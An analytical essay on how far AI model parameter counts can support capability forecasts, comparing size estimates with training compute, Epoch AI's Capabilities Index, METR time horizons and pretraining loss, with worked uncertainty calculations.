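Kimi K3 is a better case because Moonshot published its size. But K3 differs from K2 in design and training as well as size, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of size. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes its model as comparable to K3 in reasoning, with about a fifth of the parameters. DeepSeek was judging its own model against a competitor's, but it also admitted that V4.1-Flash trails "giant models" on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. To find out how much size contributed to K3's capability, Moonshot would have to train a model as small as K2 with K3's data and methods, and let it reason for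 as long as K3 does.

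## How far can size figures support a capability forecast?

Forecasting capability from size requires predicting how large a future model will be and then what a model of that size will be able to do. Forecasts of model size have a poor record, and outsiders can't check most of the recent ones.

### Two forecasts of model size

In 2021 and 2022 many people expected GPT-4 to have 100 trillion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-3. The number seems to come from an August 2021 article in Wired, in which Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, said he had heard it from OpenAI. Cerebras had just announced hardware for models of up to 120 trillion parameters, so he had a commercial reason to expect models that large. The human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, which probably helped the number spread. By late 2022 a chart showing GPT-3 as a small dot and GPT-4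 as an enormous circle was all over social media. Sam Altman dismissed the chart in an interview in January 2023. If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion is right, the forecast was 56 times too high.

Some arithmetic would have raised doubts at the time. At 16 bits each, 100 trillion weights take up 200 terabytes, so a developer would have needed 2,500 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Training a dense model of that size on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly nine times what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. The training data would have contained only one token for every 333 parameters.

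GPT-4 was nevertheless much better than GPT-3. People who expected a big improvement because of the 100 trillion figure got one, but it didn't come from having 100 trillion parameters.

The second forecast, made by Epoch AI in December 2024, was more careful. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI expected the next generation of models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, to be about as large as GPT-4 or slightly larger. It also thought that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters might perform better and cost less to run than one with 100 trillion, because developers could use computation for reasoning instead.

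Two years later we still can't check that forecast, because the new models' sizes are secret and the GPT-4 size we would compare them with comes from a leak. Claude 4 also came out as two models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which may differ a lot in size. Li's April estimate for Opus 4 was 1.4 trillion parameters, a little below GPT-4's leaked size, while Thompson's tracker lists 6 trillion, more than three times that size.

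### How an uncertain size becomes an uncertain forecast

GPT-5.5 is a good example because it has a published interval. The outside check of Li's recall test put it between 256 billion and 8.3 trillion parameters with 90% probability, a 32-fold range. Epoch AI's current estimate is that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. If two models have the same active share and the same training data, their training compute differs by the same factor as their size, so the range corresponds to

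ln(32) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 2.2 years

of growth. That is about the time between the releases of GPT-4 and o3. If the developer gave a larger model proportionally more data, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, compute would differ by a factor of 32², or about 1,000, which is 4.3 years of growth.

The forecaster also has to guess the active share and the amount of data. If the share is between 3% and 10% and OpenAI used between 30 and 60 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the lowest combination and 3.0 × 10²⁶ for the highest, a 216-fold range, equivalent to 3.3 years of growth.

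It would be bad luck for all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the combined interval is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms:

√(ln²(32) + ln²(3.3) + ln²(2)) ≈ 3.7,

which is about a 42-fold range, or 2.3 years. Nearly all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the size. Li's revised interval for GPT-5.5, from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, corresponds to 1.4 years on its own.

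All of this gets the forecaster only as far as training compute, which is itself an imperfect guide to capability.

### Training compute

Epoch AI calculates training compute from the parameter count and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The second method doesn't need the parameter count, so it can work for a closed model if someone knows the hardware.

When a developer discloses neither, Epoch AI has estimated compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve to models whose compute it knew, then found the compute that matched the closed model's score. It took the median of these values over all benchmarks. When Epoch tested this method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Using such estimates to predict benchmark scores is circular,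 because they are themselves derived from benchmark scores.

Compute has been a good predictor of how well a model of a given design will predict text. OpenAI used it to forecast GPT-4's error from much smaller models. Compute is less reliable for comparing finished products. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 although OpenAI trained it with less compute, as Epoch AI explains. Post-training, including reinforcement learning, was then a small part of total training compute. Increasing it brought very large gains, so developers used their scarce chips for post-training.

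Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and wrote that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. That forecast seems to have been right. Epoch AI's database lists 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, about 15 times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ it had listed for GPT-4.5, though both figures are rough.

The fivefold yearly growth may not last. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips doubles every 10 months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. If the largest training runs grow faster than that, they take up a larger share of the supply each year. Developers have had computing power they could shift to these runs, since OpenAI used most of its own in 2024 for experiments, but the share can't exceed 100%.

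Compute figures also leave out improvements in data and model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two by pairing each year's public model recipe with each year's public training data, from 2019 to 2025, and training small models with every pair. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of V4-Pro's training compute, and the tests were easy, so the split may be different at the frontier. But the results suggest that a forecaster who knows only a model's size and compute may miss the more important change.

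### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index measures capability directly by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI fits all the values together, so two models can have comparable scores even if they took different tests. GPT-5 has a score of exactly 150, which fixes the scale.

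The best score in Epoch AI's list rose by 14 points in about eleven months, from 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in early March 2026, or about 15 points a year. Progress was steady, and a straight line drawn through the first half of that period would have predicted the second half well.

A forecast made in early 2024 by extending the index's trend would have been too low. According to the blogger nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The change came from OpenAI's models. Scores for Anthropic's models did not speed up by a similar factor until late 2025.

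How to extrapolate now depends on what caused that second change. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted study claiming that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, progress could speed up further as the models improve. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got its gains from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In that case, each company has had one acceleration, and there is no particular reason to expect another.

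The index can also move faster than capability in general. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of problem, which may be why progress there didn't speed up.

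### METR's time horizons

An index score of 160 doesn't show which jobs a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a four-hour horizon has an even chance on a task that takes a skilled person four hours. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of the human time.

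Forecasters extrapolate the time it takes for the horizon to double. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a revised set of tasks, which changed the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Over the whole period covered, it was about 196 days in both versions. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so these rates give the following forecasts for November 2026:

| Doubling time | Forecast horizon, November 2026 |
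|---|---|
| 196 days (whole period) | 9 hours |
| 165 days (since 2023, old tasks) | 13 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023, revised tasks) | 25 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on November 20 that the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours. The fastest of the three rates predicted a figure close to this, but METR had estimated that rate when ten months of the period were already over, and the new measurement uses harder tasks. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

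METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the difference between individual people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

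Equal multiples in time horizon also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. It is therefore much easier for a developer to raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

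The most serious problem is that the tasks have clear answers and much real work doesn't. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from index scores with internal OpenAI and Google data on how long a task their models can complete in everyday work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At the current doubling time, a 33-fold gap equals a year and a half of progress. The comparison mixes different kinds of tasks, but a company deciding what to automate needs the shorter horizon from everyday work.

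Even with these problems, all three measures place a model on its own trend more precisely than an estimate of its size does:

| Measure | Uncertainty | Equivalent time on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters of GPT-5.5 | 32-fold range | 2.2 years |
| Training compute, from benchmarks | Factor of 2.2 (average error) | 6 months |
| Capabilities Index of GPT-5.2 Pro | 4.2-point range | 3 months |
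| Time horizon | Factor of 2.3 (possible systematic error) | 4 months |

The rows describe different kinds of error, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between the first row and the others is large enough to matter.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the main training stage and comes before reinforcement learning. A model's loss at the end of pretraining is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

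Loss includes the effects of size, data and design, so it should be a better guide to a base model's strength than any of them alone. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that developers should track loss and base shared safety standards on it. He published the loss of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

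A forecast depends heavily on which rate continues. A further drop of 0.05 would take four months at the new rate and more than two years at the old one. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of better training methods as early as 2027, which would make the new rate more likely to continue. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem with the base model Spud and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the recent fall was catching up, and the rate may drop again once OpenAI has worked through the backlog.

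The shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the sample of code is small, as OpenAI admits, and that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, but the blog's writer doubts it.

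Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The effect it misses can be very large. Lorica (2026) wrote in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are scores on Epoch AI's index, the gap is about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are also close in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

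Comparing loss between companies is harder still, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in eight, so the word's total loss is 2.08. A model that splits the word into two tokens has a loss of 1.04 per token, and one that splits it into three has a loss of 0.69, although both predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look better than they are. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, but the companies would also have to use the same test text.

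Nobody has a reliable way to predict a model's abilities from its loss. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

### Where size still helps

Size is still useful for forecasting things that depend on it more directly than reasoning and coding do, such as stored knowledge. Recall of obscure facts at a given model size has hardly improved over time, so someone who knows a future model's size can forecast its recall without guessing how quickly training methods will improve.

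Size also determines who can run a model. A gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 48 billion weights at 4 bits each, and somewhat fewer in practice because it also has to store the user's text. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on such a card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that continues, people will be able to run models with a new capability on their own computers, outside any company's control, within about a year of its first appearance. To know when that will happen, a regulator has to track the capability of small models, and needs parameter counts to tell which models are small enough.

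Hardware schedules can help forecast the size of the largest models, because a company can't serve a model cheaply unless a group of closely connected chips has enough memory for its weights. Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware, expects NVIDIA's next large step in such systems, Rubin Ultra NVL576, to arrive in 2027, but expects most installations to be finished only in 2029, or perhaps late 2028. On that schedule, companies without enough of Google's chips, such as OpenAI, would have to wait until about then to offer all their users models of the size that Google and Anthropic could serve in 2026 and 2027. These companies may find other hardware or better compression sooner. Outsiders can partly check the forecast, because companies announce their chip purchases more readily than their parameter counts.

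Published sizes can also help show whether arithmetic or memory is limiting developers. If total parameters keep growing while active parameters stay flat, developers are adding memory rather than arithmetic, so arithmetic is probably scarcer. If total parameters level off while developers use more training data and reasoning, memory may be scarcer. Kimi K3 has more total and active parameters than K2, which suggests that Moonshot had more memory and arithmetic available or was willing to pay more for each answer.

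### What a new parameter count is worth

Suppose a developer releases the weights of a model with 5 trillion parameters, of which 150 billion are active, and reports training it on 40 trillion tokens. Another company announces a closed model with 5 trillion parameters and discloses nothing else. In the next table, the closed model is assumed to activate 3 to 10% of its parameters and to have been trained on 30 to 60 trillion tokens.

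| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at 4 bits per weight | 2.5 TB | 2.5 TB, if the company uses 4 bits |
| Operations per token | 300 billion | 300 billion to 1 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Score on Li's recall test | About 83%, give or take 8 points | The same, if the count is right |

Outsiders can test the open model on the day it comes out. If the reported token count is right, its training compute is only about a twenty-sixth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so a record parameter count alone is no reason to expect record performance in reasoning or coding. The recall figure is less certain than it looks because 5 trillion parameters is three times the size of the largest model in Li's revised calibration.

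For the closed model, even an accurate total parameter count leaves a sevenfold range of possible training compute, equal to more than a year of growth at the trend rate. Before using the number, a forecaster should find out who supplied it, whether it is a total or an active count, and whether it describes a finished model or a plan, since plans can slip, as Grok 5's did. If the company confirms the total, the forecaster can raise the estimates of the model's factual knowledge and of the memory needed to serve it. Forecasts of how well the model will write software or do research should change very little until people outside the company have tested it.
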